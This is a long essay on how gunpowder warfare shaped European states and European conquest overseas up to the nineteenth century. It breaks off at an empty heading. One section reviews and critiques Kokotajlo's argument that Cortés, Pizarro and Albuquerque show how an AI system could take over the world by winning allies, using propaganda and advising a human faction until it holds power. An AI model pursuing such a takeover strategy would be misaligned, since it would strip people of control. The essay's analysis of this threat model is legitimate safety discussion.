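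This explains the earlier part of the period better than the later. Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues reply in *War Did Make States* (2023) that by the French Revolution most great powers had professional standing armies. A ruler who kept 180,000 men in peacetime had to pay them every year, which a rich city that could afford a good army for one summer might not have been able to do.

### Testing the argument on battles

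Gennaioli and Voth tried to measure when money began to decide wars. They start with a model of two rulers, each of whom chooses how much to spend on taking control of taxation from local lords. War may follow, and the winner takes the revenues of both. In a simplified form, the first ruler's chance of winning is

R₁^λ / (R₁^λ + R₂^λ)

where R₁ and R₂ are the two revenues and λ measures how much money matters in war.

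Suppose one ruler has a revenue of 2 and the other has 1, and ignore the damage that war does. If λ is 0, each has an even chance of winning all 3 units, so each can expect 1.5 from a war. The poorer ruler therefore gains 0.5 on average by attacking the richer one. In this case, building up the tax system mostly makes a ruler a better target. If λ is 2, the richer ruler wins 80% of the time and can expect 2.4, leaving the poorer ruler 0.6.

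War therefore discourages state-building when money matters little, but when money matters a lot, it encourages rulers of fairly united countries to raise more tax. In a divided country, where the ruler would first have to fight or buy off many local lords, the sensible choice may be to stop competing. The model thus explains why frequent war strengthened some states and weakened others, which "war made the state" does not.

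To test this, Gennaioli and Voth collected 374 European battles from 1500 to 1800 and compared the tax revenues of the two sides. Between 1500 and 1650 the richer side won less than half the time, and being much richer did not help. After 1650 the richer side won more often, and it did better the larger its revenue advantage. At most, it was about three times as likely to win as the poorer side.

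The regressions are less convincing than this comparison. They include only 38 battles from before 1650, against 215 from afterwards. The estimated effect of revenue is 0.45 for the earlier period and 0.62 for the later one, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect grew. The later estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, the loosest in common use.

They also looked at which states fell behind. After 1650, divided states had a 33% chance of seeing taxes fall relative to wages from one half-century to the next, compared with 12.5% for more united states. Before 1650, the figures were 12.5% and zero. This fits the model, but Europe had few large states, so a handful of cases can change these percentages a lot.

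Black's objection is a problem for any study of this kind, because strong governments may have chosen to fight more. Gennaioli and Voth therefore also looked at wars among a country's neighbours, which its own government presumably did not cause. More fighting among neighbours was associated with higher taxes at home. That supports Tilly, but neighbours' wars were a fairly weak predictor of how often a country itself went to war. Gennaioli and Voth say their main aim was to check whether the data are consistent with their theory, not to prove cause and effect.

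### Counting states and measuring land

Abramson mapped every European state from 1100 to 1790 and found 263 in 1490 and 215 in 1790, a fall of only 18%. He counted a territory as a state if no foreign power occupied it, it could tax, and it did not share its ruler with another territory. His count differs sharply from the claim in the 2012 draft of Gennaioli and Voth's paper that only a handful of powerful, centralised nation states remained by 1800. It also implies that most of the drop to Tilly's 25 came after the French Revolution, though Tilly and Abramson do not count states in quite the same way.

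A few very large states raised the average size of a state from about 33,000 square kilometres in 1400 to 71,000 in 1790, but the median state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to 290 in 1790. Small states also survived better than large ones. Among states that had already lasted a century, a fairly large one was about a third less likely to survive the next period than a fairly small one. Abramson found no sign that this pattern changed when the new weapons arrived.

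He attributes the pattern to towns. Rich townspeople could pay for their own defence, so small states multiplied in the belt of cities from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy, and large ones formed mostly outside it. Independence might itself have helped towns grow, so he used changes in how well the climate suited wheat and similar crops to isolate the effect of towns on borders. Doubling the urban population of a square 100 kilometres across added 0.4 to 0.9 of a state.

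Cederman and colleagues matched Abramson's borders with 346 wars between states. They think that counting every state equally gives too much weight to tiny territories, especially those in the Holy Roman Empire, the loose federation that covered much of central Europe. They instead measure the probability that two randomly chosen points in Europe belong to the same state, which is calculated by squaring each state's share of the land and adding the results. A state with a fifth of Europe contributes 0.04, while forty states that share another fifth equally contribute 0.001 in total.

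This index rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790, so land had become much more concentrated even though most states were tiny. The share of land seems a better guide to who held power than the size of the median state, because an independent abbey in Germany did very little to limit what Russia could do. Land is still only a rough measure of power, as Venice's revenue shows.

The index does not show what caused the change. Marriage probably explains some of the steep rise in the early sixteenth century, because the Spanish and Austrian lands of the Habsburg family appear in the data as one state for part of that century. Cederman and colleagues therefore checked whether states had fought each other before land passed from one to the other. Prussia and Russia grew mainly through war, but between 1490 and 1790 France gained slightly more land peacefully than by fighting.

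Across all pairs of states, a large state was much more likely to take land from a smaller one during a war than in peacetime. States that had already gained land by war also tended to gain more. Conquered provinces brought in taxes that could pay for the next army, and experience improved the army. But when Cederman and colleagues compared each state only with its own past, the effect of earlier conquests became too small to distinguish from zero. It reappeared when they compared each pair of states only with that pair's own past.

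Abramson may have found large states disappearing more often because his figures include states that ended peacefully, for example when two ruling families merged. In wartime, small states were more likely to disappear. According to Works in Progress' *The entrepreneurial state*, the average European state with at least one city survived for less than a century.

These studies are fairly good evidence that war concentrated land in Europe, but much weaker evidence that guns did, because none of them measures guns. Gennaioli and Voth infer the effect of new weapons from a difference between two periods. Cederman and colleagues find that war and expansion were linked in every century from the fifteenth onwards, and that the link grew stronger over time. This pattern is consistent with rising military costs, but also with many other changes.

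### Prussia, Poland-Lithuania and the Dutch Republic

Brandenburg-Prussia, Poland-Lithuania and the Dutch Republic all fought with cannon and muskets, but by the late eighteenth century they had very different governments and prospects.

At the start of the period, Brandenburg-Prussia was a scattered set of mostly rural territories, and Swedish troops occupied its heartland during the Thirty Years' War. Its rulers responded by building an autocracy. According to the political scientist Brian Downing, they bound the nobles to the state and the peasants to the land as serfs. By 1780 Prussia had almost as many soldiers as France. During the Seven Years' War (1756–63), Frederick the Great took between 55 and 82 million thalers, the local silver coin, from Saxony and other occupied lands, enough to cover a third to a half of the war's cost.

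The Dutch Republic kept its assemblies and collected even more tax. *Different Paths to the Modern State in Europe* (Karaman and Pamuk, 2013) compares the revenues of twelve states from 1500 to 1800. By the end of the period, Dutch taxes per head were the highest of the twelve, at more than 20 days of an unskilled worker's wages a year. Customs duties made up only about a tenth of Dutch taxes, so the revenue did not come mainly from taxing trade. During their revolt against Spain, the provinces had also accepted joint responsibility for war debts. Lenders could then expect repayment out of future taxes, so they charged less interest.

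Poland-Lithuania had an assembly too, the sejm, in which the nobles could pass laws only if they all agreed. This rule blocked attempts at reform. Taxes per head stayed below five days' wages. Poland's total revenue fell from half of England's in 1500 to about 5% of it by 1780. Poland's neighbours, including Prussia, divided up part of its territory in 1772 and the rest later.

Karaman and Pamuk attribute the difference to who sat in the assembly. Merchants and other townspeople often wanted a strong central state to protect their business, while landowners feared that royal officials would take over their local rights. An assembly let either group organise, so it helped Dutch townspeople agree on taxes and Polish landowners refuse them. Prussia's landowners also disliked central taxation, but without a strong assembly they found it much harder to act together against the ruler.

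The data support this explanation. Across the twelve states, having an assembly did not affect tax revenue on average. Under the pressure of war, however, revenue tended to rise more in urban states with assemblies and in rural states without them. With only twelve states, one or two unusual histories could affect this result, but it explains why historians can find good examples of both assemblies and autocrats winning wars.

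Downing puts more weight on geography and luck. He argues that England, Sweden and Holland kept their medieval assemblies because they could escape invasion, or could pay for war without demanding too much from their own people. England and Holland drew on trade, while Sweden's army took so much from occupied territory in Germany during the Thirty Years' War that the government hardly needed to raise taxes at home. France and Prussia had dangerous neighbours and mainly agricultural economies, so their rulers demanded far more from their subjects and overrode the institutions that stood in the way.

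Downing's argument overlaps with Karaman and Pamuk's, since a trading country is usually an urban one. They differ more over the role of assemblies. Downing treats an assembly mainly as something a lucky country was able to keep, while Karaman and Pamuk think it could itself be the reason a country financed its wars so well. Dutch borrowing fits Karaman and Pamuk's view better, because lenders trusted the provinces' joint promise to repay.

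Good institutions did not fully make up for the Dutch Republic's small size. Its army shrank from 90,000 men in 1700 to 27,000 in 1780, while much larger states learned to tax more heavily. Dutch revenue grew fourfold over the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and England's grew more than sixtyfold between the early sixteenth century and the late eighteenth.

### Were guns the cause?

The timing suggests that guns were not the main reason kings gained power. Siege guns and artillery fortresses were both in use by the 1520s, but in Gennaioli and Voth's data the richer side gained no clear advantage until after 1650. By then governments were keeping trained year-round armies and large fleets of purpose-built warships. These cost far more than a train of siege guns, and rulers had to pay for them every year. Gunpowder was part of the reason for such forces, since musketeers needed long training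 and warships carried heavy guns, but a state also had to be able to maintain them.

Guns alone were not enough to concentrate power in a ruler's hands. The Ottomans took Constantinople with some of the best artillery of the fifteenth century and still had 120,000 soldiers in 1780, but their central government collected no more tax per head, relative to wages, than it had in 1500.

Gunpowder may not have been necessary either. Hui argues in *How Tilly's State Formation Paradigm is Revolutionizing the Study of Chinese Statemaking* that war produced bureaucracy in China long before it did in Europe. Gennaioli and Voth disagree, listing early China among the places where constant fighting did not create capable, centralised states. If Hui is right, any kind of war that rewards large, well-organised armies could have had a similar effect.

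Most plausibly, gunpowder made it more expensive to remain a great power, and existing institutions largely determined who could afford it. The political scientist Spruyt adds in *War, Trade, and State Formation* that a government can monopolise violence only if people regard it as at least partly legitimate, and that governments that succeed also tend to have reasonably efficient administration and the ability to raise revenue. Guns did not give a king legitimacy, efficient administration or revenue, but they made him more powerful where he already had these or could build them. The same pressures also strengthened the Dutch Republic, which had no king.

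No state came close to ruling the others. The index that Cederman and colleagues use would be 1 if a single empire held all of Europe, and in 1790 it was still only 0.23. States that could not win alone formed alliances, copied successful armies or sheltered behind difficult terrain. The new methods spread well enough among the large states to keep several of them competitive. Poland dropped out even though its nobles could buy the same muskets as the Prussians, because reforming its government required the agreement of every member of its parliament, the sejm.

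## European conquest overseas before 1800

Rulers in Europe who had guns usually faced rivals who had them too, but overseas, Europeans met some peoples who had none. Between 1519 and 1533, Spanish adventurers overthrew the two largest empires in the Americas. Portuguese fleets had already begun seizing ports around the Indian Ocean.

Hernán Cortés invaded Mexico in defiance of his superiors. The Aztec emperor, Moctezuma, received Cortés in the capital, Tenochtitlan, and Cortés took him hostage. The Aztecs drove the Spaniards out in 1520, killing many of them, but Cortés returned the next year with an army drawn mostly from Tlaxcala and other cities hostile to the Aztecs. Tenochtitlan stood in a lake, so he built thirteen small warships for the siege.

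Francisco Pizarro used a similar method in Peru. In 1532 he invited the Inca emperor Atahualpa to a meeting, ambushed his attendants and captured him. He collected a huge ransom, had Atahualpa killed anyway, and took the capital, Cuzco, with help from Incas who had backed Atahualpa's brother in a recent civil war.

Afonso de Albuquerque, the governor of Portuguese India, captured Goa in 1510 and Melaka, a great trading port on the Malay Peninsula, in 1511. *Arms and the Asian* (Subrahmanyam and Parker, 2008) describes Melaka as a city of more than 100,000 people with no regular walls and few trained gunners. Bombardment from the Portuguese ships failed, so Albuquerque's men stormed the wooden stockade on the shore, and the inhabitants fled.

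| Campaign | Europeans | Local allies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés in Mexico, 1519–21 | About 500 at first, about 900 at the final siege | About 75,000 at the final siege | Spain ruled Mexico for three centuries |
| Pizarro in Peru, 1532–33 | 168 when he captured Atahualpa | Few at first, thousands later | Spain ruled Peru for nearly three centuries |
| Albuquerque at Melaka, 1511 | 1,500 | 800, Chinese and Indian | Portugal held one port for 130 years |

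### The conquistadors as a precedent for AI

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, uses these three campaigns to argue that an AI system could take over the world without overwhelming superiority (Kokotajlo 2020). He points out that the conquistadors never came close to being stronger than everyone else combined. He was answering people who thought an AI takeover nearly impossible because a system that started in a laboratory with very few resources would need almost godlike powers to become that strong.

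The conquistadors' technology was better than their opponents' but had obvious limits. In his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo pointed out that their guns took two minutes to reload, so they mostly fought with swords. Many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. The Aztecs killed many of the Spaniards and nearly wiped them out several times.

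Kokotajlo therefore doubts that equipment alone explains the result. He does not think 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his weapons, trained them thoroughly and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better than he did.

He thinks the Europeans also had more diplomatic and strategic skill, mostly from experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent about a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa. Pizarro could learn from Cortés. The Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with invaders like these, and they misjudged what the Spaniards were willing to do.

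In the talk, he describes conquest as a diplomatic process. A conqueror has to persuade people to obey him by beating his rivals and becoming the leader everyone expects everyone else to follow. A conqueror can start small because each victory brings new allies for the next battle.

Kokotajlo concludes that an AI system would not need fantastic new weapons. Better software for drones, cyberattacks and propaganda might be enough, along with the skill to win human supporters. He imagines a war in which one human faction takes advice from AI systems and wins, and the advisers end up in charge. (He argues elsewhere that faster research could also give an AI a much bigger technical lead, but the conquistador argument does not depend on this.)

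The conquistadors had two other handicaps that he thinks an AI might share. They knew very little about the places they invaded, and they fought among themselves. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish army sent to arrest him, and Pizarro fought a civil war against other Spaniards.

### Disease, allies and failed expeditions

Several of Kokotajlo's readers objected that disease was the main cause of the Spanish victories. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520, after the Aztecs had driven Cortés out and before he came back. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor, and the civil war began over who would succeed him.

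Kokotajlo replies that disease gave Albuquerque no such help. He also doubts that epidemics reduced the strength of the American empires by more than about 90%. With a 90% reduction, a small force that overthrew a society 10,000 times its size would still have overthrown the equivalent of one 1,000 times its size. But a state that loses most of its people may lose an even larger share of its power, because it also loses the chain of command that lets the survivors act together. Kokotajlo at one point limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but dropped the limit after reading three long histories of the conquests.

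He is probably right that 90% is too high for the period of the conquests, since most of the deaths came in the decades afterwards. Smallpox also killed many of Cortés's allies. But it seems a mistake to drop the limit. Both American empires were in crisis when they fell, and Albuquerque did not overthrow an empire, so none of the three cases shows a small force conquering a large state that was in good order.

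Kokotajlo says that 98% of Cortés's army was native. This fits his account of conquest as diplomacy, but it also means that the force that took Tenochtitlan was not small. In *What Military Revolution?*, Jacob (2022) attributes the victory largely to internal struggles that Cortés exploited, and adds that local rulers used Europeans in the same way. In Florida, for example, King Outina used French soldiers to defeat one of his enemies. Cortés's Tlaxcalan allies may well have thought they were doing the same with him.

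Kokotajlo suggests that the Spaniards, and not the Tlaxcalans, ended up ruling Mexico because they had more diplomatic skill and were united where it mattered. They also had a safe base across the ocean. Spain could send more ships and men after a defeat, while no American state could attack Spain.

A brief military lead can have lasting effects if its holder quickly uses it to replace a government. When Spain invaded the Inca Empire, horses terrified armies that had never faced them, and small groups of riders routed thousands of men. Inca armies later grew used to horses and won more often in open battle, but by then Spain controlled the capital and had many allies. Spain's advantage in battle shrank within a few years, but Spain kept the territory for centuries.

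The success rate of such expeditions is harder to establish. When asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, but he did not know about the rest of the world. He found Albuquerque by searching for a third success, having predicted that he would find one. The correct prediction is some evidence of a pattern, but searching for successes cannot show how many people tried and failed.

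Europeans had some well-documented failures in Asia. The Portuguese adventurer Filipe de Brito and a band of mercenaries established themselves in lower Burma in 1599 but lasted only until 1613. A French expedition to Siam in 1687–88 also did surprisingly well at first. Subrahmanyam and Parker describe both as isolated episodes. In 1632, the Portuguese at Hughli in Bengal fought the Mughals, who ruled most of northern India, and lost.

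### The Portuguese in the Indian Ocean

Albuquerque's case is especially important to Kokotajlo's argument because epidemics did not help him. His victories brought Portugal a chain of ports and some control over trade. The sultanate of Bijapur lost Goa to him but survived, and he never tried to conquer the interior of India.

A force the size of Pizarro's could not have destroyed the Mughal Empire, because Europeans faced better-armed enemies in Asia than in America. Subrahmanyam and Parker report that the Portuguese repeatedly pointed out that their enemies in Asia had guns and steel swords, whereas those in America had wooden clubs and obsidian knives.

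At sea, the Portuguese had a large lead at first. When they bombarded the Indian port of Calicut in 1500, nobody could fire back effectively. Two years later, eighteen Portuguese ships met about ninety Indian ones off the Malabar Coast. The Portuguese sailed through them in a line, firing heavy guns at their hulls, then turned round and did it again. The Indian ships' many guns were too small to do much damage. The Portuguese sank several ships and killed huge numbers of people, with hardly any losses of their own.

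This did not last long. In March 1508, a fleet from Egypt and the Indian state of Gujarat defeated a Portuguese fleet at Chaul, and one of its heavy guns helped sink the Portuguese commander's ship. The Portuguese were short of gunpowder, and historians disagree about whether their defeat was a fluke. A year later, the Portuguese beat the same Egyptian force off Diu. Subrahmanyam and Parker attribute that victory mainly to the desertion of the Egyptians' local allies before the battle.

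By 1513, Albuquerque was telling his king that Goa produced better iron guns than Germany. He also complained that the people he was fighting now used artillery and fortresses as the Portuguese did. Muslim merchants from Kerala armed their ships and kept trading with Arabia despite Portuguese attempts to stop them.

Portugal's forts lasted much longer than its lead in gunnery. At Melaka, Albuquerque's men tore down mosques and houses and used the stone to build a castle. The city's defences then withstood many sieges by its Asian neighbours. It fell in 1641 to a European rival, the Dutch East India Company, a trading company with its own army and fleet.

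### A third of the world's land

Parker credits the military revolution with helping Europeans gain more than a third of the world's land between 1500 and 1800. Most of this land was in the Americas and Siberia, and Europeans had very little control over much of it. Subrahmanyam and Parker argue that even a slight advantage in firearms, cavalry or discipline was decisive there, because the inhabitants had been cut off from developments elsewhere. They also accept that the Spaniards in Mexico and Peru hardly needed the new methods, since the Spaniards fought few sieges and even fewer battles at sea.

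Europeans gained the most land where they faced the weakest resistance, and the advanced states of Asia mostly kept them out until much later. The total land gained is therefore not very good evidence that the new methods made conquest possible. Historians still debate whether Europeans had any general military advantage, according to *The First World Empire*, Resenha Crítica's review of a book on Portugal.

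The political scientist Jason Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* (2018) that the features that defined the military revolution in Europe were missing from European expeditions elsewhere. European states sent almost nothing overseas like the huge armies they used against one another. Small groups of private adventurers and chartered companies carried out most of the expansion, as the New York Journal of Books notes in its review of *Empires of the Weak*, the book in which Sharman developed his argument.

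He attributes their success mainly to local support and, above all, to deference, meaning that Europeans generally avoided fighting powerful states and accepted their terms. In *Empires of the Weak*, another review of the book, Kinkel (2019) notes that traders did business in Asia with the permission of Asian rulers. If so, Europeans owed much of their apparent power to the tolerance of rulers who had little interest in the sea and profited from the trade.

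North Africa is a good test because European states did send large armies there. Asian Review of Books' *Empires of the Weak* cites these campaigns as costly failures. King Sebastian of Portugal, for instance, invaded Morocco in 1578 and died there along with much of his army. Europeans won their greatest victories with tiny forces in America and suffered some of their worst defeats with big armies close to home. This is hard to explain if the new methods were the main reason for European expansion.

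Sharman's argument is less convincing at sea and along the coast. Traders who deferred to a ruler on land could still bombard his port, and a good fort let a few hundred men stay where they were no longer welcome. Subrahmanyam and Parker think the artillery fortress, with its low walls and angled bastions, was useful everywhere Europeans went, but Black suggests that Asian armies could take these forts fairly easily when they wanted to. One of the best-documented tests of the forts' strength came on Taiwan.

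### Koxinga and the Dutch on Taiwan

In 1661 the Chinese warlord Koxinga invaded Taiwan, where the Dutch East India Company had a colony. He controlled part of China's south coast and drew much of his income from sea trade. *An Accelerating Divergence?* (Andrade, 2011) uses the war to compare the two sides' weapons and training in detail.

Koxinga's army came from a long tradition of gunpowder warfare. The Chinese had true guns by the mid-thirteenth century, and the founders of the Ming dynasty used them to win power in the fourteenth. By the 1380s, some Chinese soldiers were firing in volleys, two centuries before the Dutch. The Ming also rotated units through the capital for gun training. When Portuguese guns arrived in the sixteenth century, the emperor set up a board to study and copy them and to train soldiers to use them.

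Dutch muskets and drill were little help on Taiwan. Dutch musketeers fought two pitched battles against Koxinga's army and broke and ran in both, even though most of his men carried bows or long-handled blades. Koxinga trained his troops personally and punished their officers for even slight mistakes in drill. Two battles are a small sample, and Andrade cautions that numbers, terrain and leadership may have affected the results. Still, the defeats make it hard to believe that European drill gave soldiers a decisive advantage everywhere.

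The Dutch also had no advantage in cannon. Their own commander complained that the Chinese gunners were far better than his. Dutch mortars that fired exploding shells were an exception, and seem to have surprised Koxinga's men. Some of Koxinga's guns may have come from the Portuguese colony of Macau, but many were Chinese.

Dutch ships, however, were much more powerful than Chinese ones. A typical Chinese war junk had eight to ten cannon, while a Dutch warship could have thirty or more. Before one battle, Chinese commanders with more than a hundred ships admitted in a letter to a Dutch admiral with fifteen that they could not fight him ship against ship. Koxinga's lighter boats did better in shallow water, where the large Dutch ships could not follow them.

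The Dutch could also sail much closer to the wind. Koxinga timed his invasion so that the monsoon would keep the colony from calling Java for help. But a small Dutch ship made the journey against the wind, and a relief fleet arrived about three months later. At first Koxinga could not believe that it had come to fight him.

Koxinga had even more trouble with the Dutch fort, Zeelandia Castle. It was far smaller than the walled Chinese cities he had captured, and he expected to take it easily. But its bastions let the defenders cover every angle with crossfire, which Chinese walls, though very thick, did not. When his troops tried to storm the fort, musket and cannon fire cut them down. Each time he improved his attack, the Dutch built new works to block it.

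The siege lasted nine months, and as many as half of Koxinga's men died of hunger and disease. Eventually a German soldier deserted from the Dutch side and helped Koxinga design better siegeworks. His guns then broke one of the key defences, and the Dutch surrendered in February 1662.

Andrade had earlier written that Koxinga won with little trouble, but he changed his mind after studying the detailed records. He now thinks the Dutch might have won if they had used their relief fleet to cut off Koxinga's rice supply from China. His findings support Parker's argument about ships and fortresses but weaken the one about muskets and drill. They also suggest that although a fort could hold off a far larger army, its defenders could not keep its design secret.

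Andrade concludes that Europe and China were modernising in similar ways, but Europe was moving faster, so a slight gap was beginning to widen. In *Ways of War*, a later summary of his research, he writes that China kept military parity or superiority well into the eighteenth century. If he is right, Europeans had no general lead over China for at least two hundred years after the Portuguese first arrived there.

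### Copying guns and paying gunners

Other Asian states also adopted new weapons quickly. Portuguese visitors brought European-style handguns to Japan in 1543, and local warlords soon had their own smiths making them. By 1575, the warlord Oda Nobunaga could field 3,000 gunmen at Nagashino. They fired in volleys about twenty years before Willem Lodewijk described the idea to his cousin. Nobunaga also built a castle with stone walls angled so that defenders could cover one wall from another. Subrahmanyam and Parker found no document linking these ideas to Europe and think the Japanese probably developed them independently.

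Europeans were only one source of the new weapons. Ottoman guns and gunners reached India and Iran by land and sea, and firearms were in use in western India by the 1490s, before the first Portuguese ships arrived. Babur, the founder of the Mughal Empire, won the battle of Panipat in 1526 with gunmen behind a line of carts, an arrangement he borrowed from the Ottomans. His archers and cavalry probably contributed more to the victory, but within a decade firearms were common in the armies of northern India.

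Hired experts helped the technology spread. By 1600, perhaps 5,000 Christian deserters and adventurers were working for rulers in South Asia, along with even more men from Ottoman lands. In the 1630s an English convert to Islam commanded the guns of the sultan's fortress at Makassar, in what is now Indonesia. The Dutch needed a six-month siege, local allies and a ten-day assault to take that fortress in 1669.

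The Manchus, who came from north-east of China, were among the fastest to learn to make and use European guns. In 1618 they went to war against the Ming with an army almost entirely of mounted archers. In 1629 they captured some European guns and a Chinese crew who knew how to cast more. Their leader, Hong Taiji, kept the crew and offered large rewards to anyone else with the same skills. Within two years he had forty European-style guns and men to fire them.

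The Ming had more money and better access to European experts, but made much poorer use of both. The emperor summoned about 400 experts from Macau to bring guns to Beijing. The merchants of Canton sabotaged the mission because they feared the emperor would reward the Portuguese with better trading rights. In the early 1640s Adam Schall, a Jesuit priest in Beijing, designed guns for the dynasty, and its foundries cast about 500. But when a rebel army reached the city in 1644, the garrison had gone five months without pay. Some of its defenders opened a gate, and the emperor hanged himself. The Manchus then took over China with the help of a powerful artillery train.

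Elsewhere, soldiers lacked the training to use guns. The Safavid rulers of Iran lost badly to Ottoman firepower at Chaldiran in 1514, so the shah ordered 2,000 handguns. An Iranian agent captured two years later said that only twenty men, all deserters from the Ottoman army, could use them properly, and that the rest burned their eyes and faces. Over the following century the Safavids recruited slave soldiers and mercenaries and built a more effective army.

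The sultan of Bijapur had at least 400 heavy guns when he fought the southern Indian kingdom of Vijayanagara at Raichur in 1520. His gunners could not reload before the enemy cavalry reached them, and he lost. He might have done better to stay behind his walls, because Vijayanagara had no guns to breach them.

In each of these cases, rulers could acquire guns more easily than they could build the institutions needed to use them well. A ruler could buy cannon or hire a gun founder within a year or two, but he might need decades to build an army that he could train and pay reliably. This weakens the argument that fast diffusion always cancels a lead. However, Asian states that were already well organised could close the gap with Europeans very quickly.

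### Hoffman's tournament

Although copying was fast, Europeans eventually pulled ahead. By the eighteenth century they dominated gunpowder technology, even though China had invented it and armies in Asia and the Middle East had used it expertly. Hoffman, in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012), argues that competition alone cannot explain this lead, since rulers elsewhere competed too. In his view, European rulers competed in an unusual way, in a repeated tournament whose winner took the prize.

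In his model, two rulers decide whether to fight over a prize worth P, such as territory or glory. A ruler who fights pays a fixed cost b, for example to set up a navy or a tax system. He then chooses how much to spend on military resources, z. Each unit costs him c, which is low if he can tax and borrow easily and high if his subjects resist. The first ruler's chance of winning is his share of the total resources:

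z₁ / (z₁ + z₂)

If both fight, each keeps adding resources until another unit costs more than it is worth. Together they end up with P / (c₁ + c₂) units, so they spend most heavily when the prize is valuable and both can raise money cheaply. But one ruler may prefer not to fight at all. If the second ruler has the higher costs, he fights only when

P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)²

If the prize is worth nine times the fixed cost, the second ruler will fight as long as his costs are no more than double his rival's. If his costs are three times as high, he will fight only if the prize is worth at least sixteen times the fixed cost. Both rulers will therefore spend heavily only if they are fairly evenly matched.

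Hoffman then links spending to innovation. Rulers learn by fighting, and each unit of resources gives them another chance to find a better gun, ship or tactic. They keep the best one they find, and in the next war their rivals copy it. The likely improvement also depends on how much better the technology can still get. After many centuries of development, cavalry could improve only a little, while gunpowder weapons could still improve a lot.

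For rapid progress, the model needs four things at once:

- rulers must fight often
- they must spend a great deal on war
- they must spend it on gunpowder weapons and not on older methods
- they must be able to adopt one another's improvements easily.

Western Europe had all four conditions for centuries. China's emperors mostly fought nomads on the steppe, where early guns were less useful. Indian rulers fought frequently but found it harder to raise money from their subjects. In Japan the tournament ended when the Tokugawa family won it and unified the country. The Tokugawa limited each lord to one castle in 1615 and reduced the manufacture of guns. Japan then had almost two centuries without war and little reason to improve its weapons.

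Japan fits poorly with the idea that a dominant power will keep extending its lead. In Hoffman's model, a ruler with no serious rivals has little reason to fight or spend on war, so innovation slows. The conditions that made Europeans so good at war also kept any one of them from staying far ahead of the others.

Hoffman's model explains the eighteenth century better than the sixteenth. Cortés and Pizarro succeeded before Europe had most of the improvements that Hoffman wants to explain, and their guns played only a small part in their victories. Jacob would also object to explaining European expansion mainly by military superiority, since he emphasizes divided opponents and local allies. The two explanations are compatible, though, and the British needed both kinds of advantage in India.

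### The British in India

The British East India Company, another trading company with its own army, made its breakthrough at Plassey in Bengal in 1757. It had told its commander, Robert Clive, to set up a modest trading post and keep out of local politics. Instead he made a secret deal with Mir Jafar, the commander of the Bengali army, who changed sides with a large part of his troops. In 1765 the Company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

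By the 1790s, taxes had given the East India Company more revenue than any Indian state. It used the money to hire Indian soldiers, and Indian bankers gave it plenty of credit. According to Jacob, it then attacked local rulers one at a time, exploiting the divisions among them. Each conquest helped to pay for the next, much as in Kokotajlo's account of Mexico, though in India the process took decades.

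Abdul Karim, a writer from Delhi, gave a similar explanation in the mid-eighteenth century. He thought Europeans succeeded because they acted together, while Indian nobles did not. He also admired the Europeans' soldiers and craftsmen, but he emphasized their unity more.

Some Indian rulers did catch up militarily. Haidar Ali and his son Tipu Sultan, who ruled Mysore in southern India, reformed their army in the 1770s and 1780s and seriously alarmed the Company. Jacob thinks reforms like these came too late to overcome the Company's financial advantage. Mysore also tried to build a navy, but the British still controlled the sea. The Company needed four wars to defeat Mysore, and its army killed Tipu in the last one, in 1799. By then the Company had been trading in India for nearly two centuries.

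## Industrial weapons and the conquests of the nineteenth century

In January 1842 Afghan fighters wiped out a British army as it retreated from Kabul. Headrick (2010) writes in *Imperialism and Technology*, the introduction to *Power over Peoples*, that Europeans had by then reached the limit of what their weapons, tactics and organisation could win. The French were conquering Algeria at great cost, and many attempts to enter tropical Africa had failed. But European states were already starting to use the products of the Industrial Revolution for conquest, and within about seventy years they controlled most of the world's land.

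In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, Hoffman puts the share of the world's land under European control at 35% in 1800 and 84% in 1914. These totals include Europe itself (8%), the Russian Empire and former colonies such as the United States. Both figures come from a 1973 book by the historian D. K. Fieldhouse, who gave no source for them, so Hoffman recalculated them. He got 83% to 84.4% for 1914, but 36% to 51% for 1800, depending on how much of their claimed land in the Americas and Russian Asia Europeans actually controlled. The gain over the century was therefore about a third to a half of the world's land.

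The nineteenth-century conquests are the best historical evidence that a large technological lead can bring conquest on a huge scale. But industrial weapons do not explain how Europeans got ahead in the first place. Hoffman points out that Europeans already controlled 35% of the world's land before industry had spread much beyond Britain.

### What each technology changed

Sailing ships gave Europeans control of many coasts but were too awkward to go far up rivers, as Saylor Academy's *Facilitating Imperialism through Advanced Technologies* explains. Steamers could carry guns and soldiers upstream, even against the wind.

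*Imperialism and War Technology*, a summary of a 1979 article by Headrick, reports that tropical diseases, especially malaria, often killed more than half the Europeans on early expeditions into the African interior. Doctors had long treated fevers with quinine, a drug from the bark of a South American tree. From about 1850, Europeans also took it regularly to prevent illness, although nobody yet knew that mosquitoes carried malaria. In 1854 the naval surgeon William Baikie led a steamer up the Niger, gave the crew quinine and brought everyone back alive.

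Until the 1830s, British soldiers used a musket much like the one their predecessors had carried at Blenheim in 1704. Percussion caps, which explode when struck, then replaced the musket's flint and made guns more reliable in the rain. Rifling, a set of spiral grooves inside the barrel, spun the bullet so that it flew straighter. Breech-loading rifles let a soldier load from the back of the barrel, so he could fire several times faster and reload lying down.

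The Maxim gun, which appeared in the 1880s, used the recoil of each shot to load and fire the next, about ten times a second. In a battle in southern Africa in 1893, about 700 men on the British South Africa Company's side used five Maxims to help repel more than 5,000 Ndebele warriors. The company's side killed about 1,500 warriors and lost a handful of British soldiers, according to OODA Loop's *A.I. Is Changing War. We Are Not Ready*.

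Railways let armies feed themselves far from a port or a navigable river. The telegraph mostly changed how governments controlled their forces. In the 1830s a letter from London could take five months or more to reach India by sail. After engineers completed an undersea cable in 1870, a message took hours.

Machine guns and fast-firing rifles were most useful to soldiers defending a position. African and Asian armies usually attacked, which made the European advantage look larger than it was. In the First World War, when both sides had these guns, European generals learned how hard it was to attack against them.

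### The First Opium War

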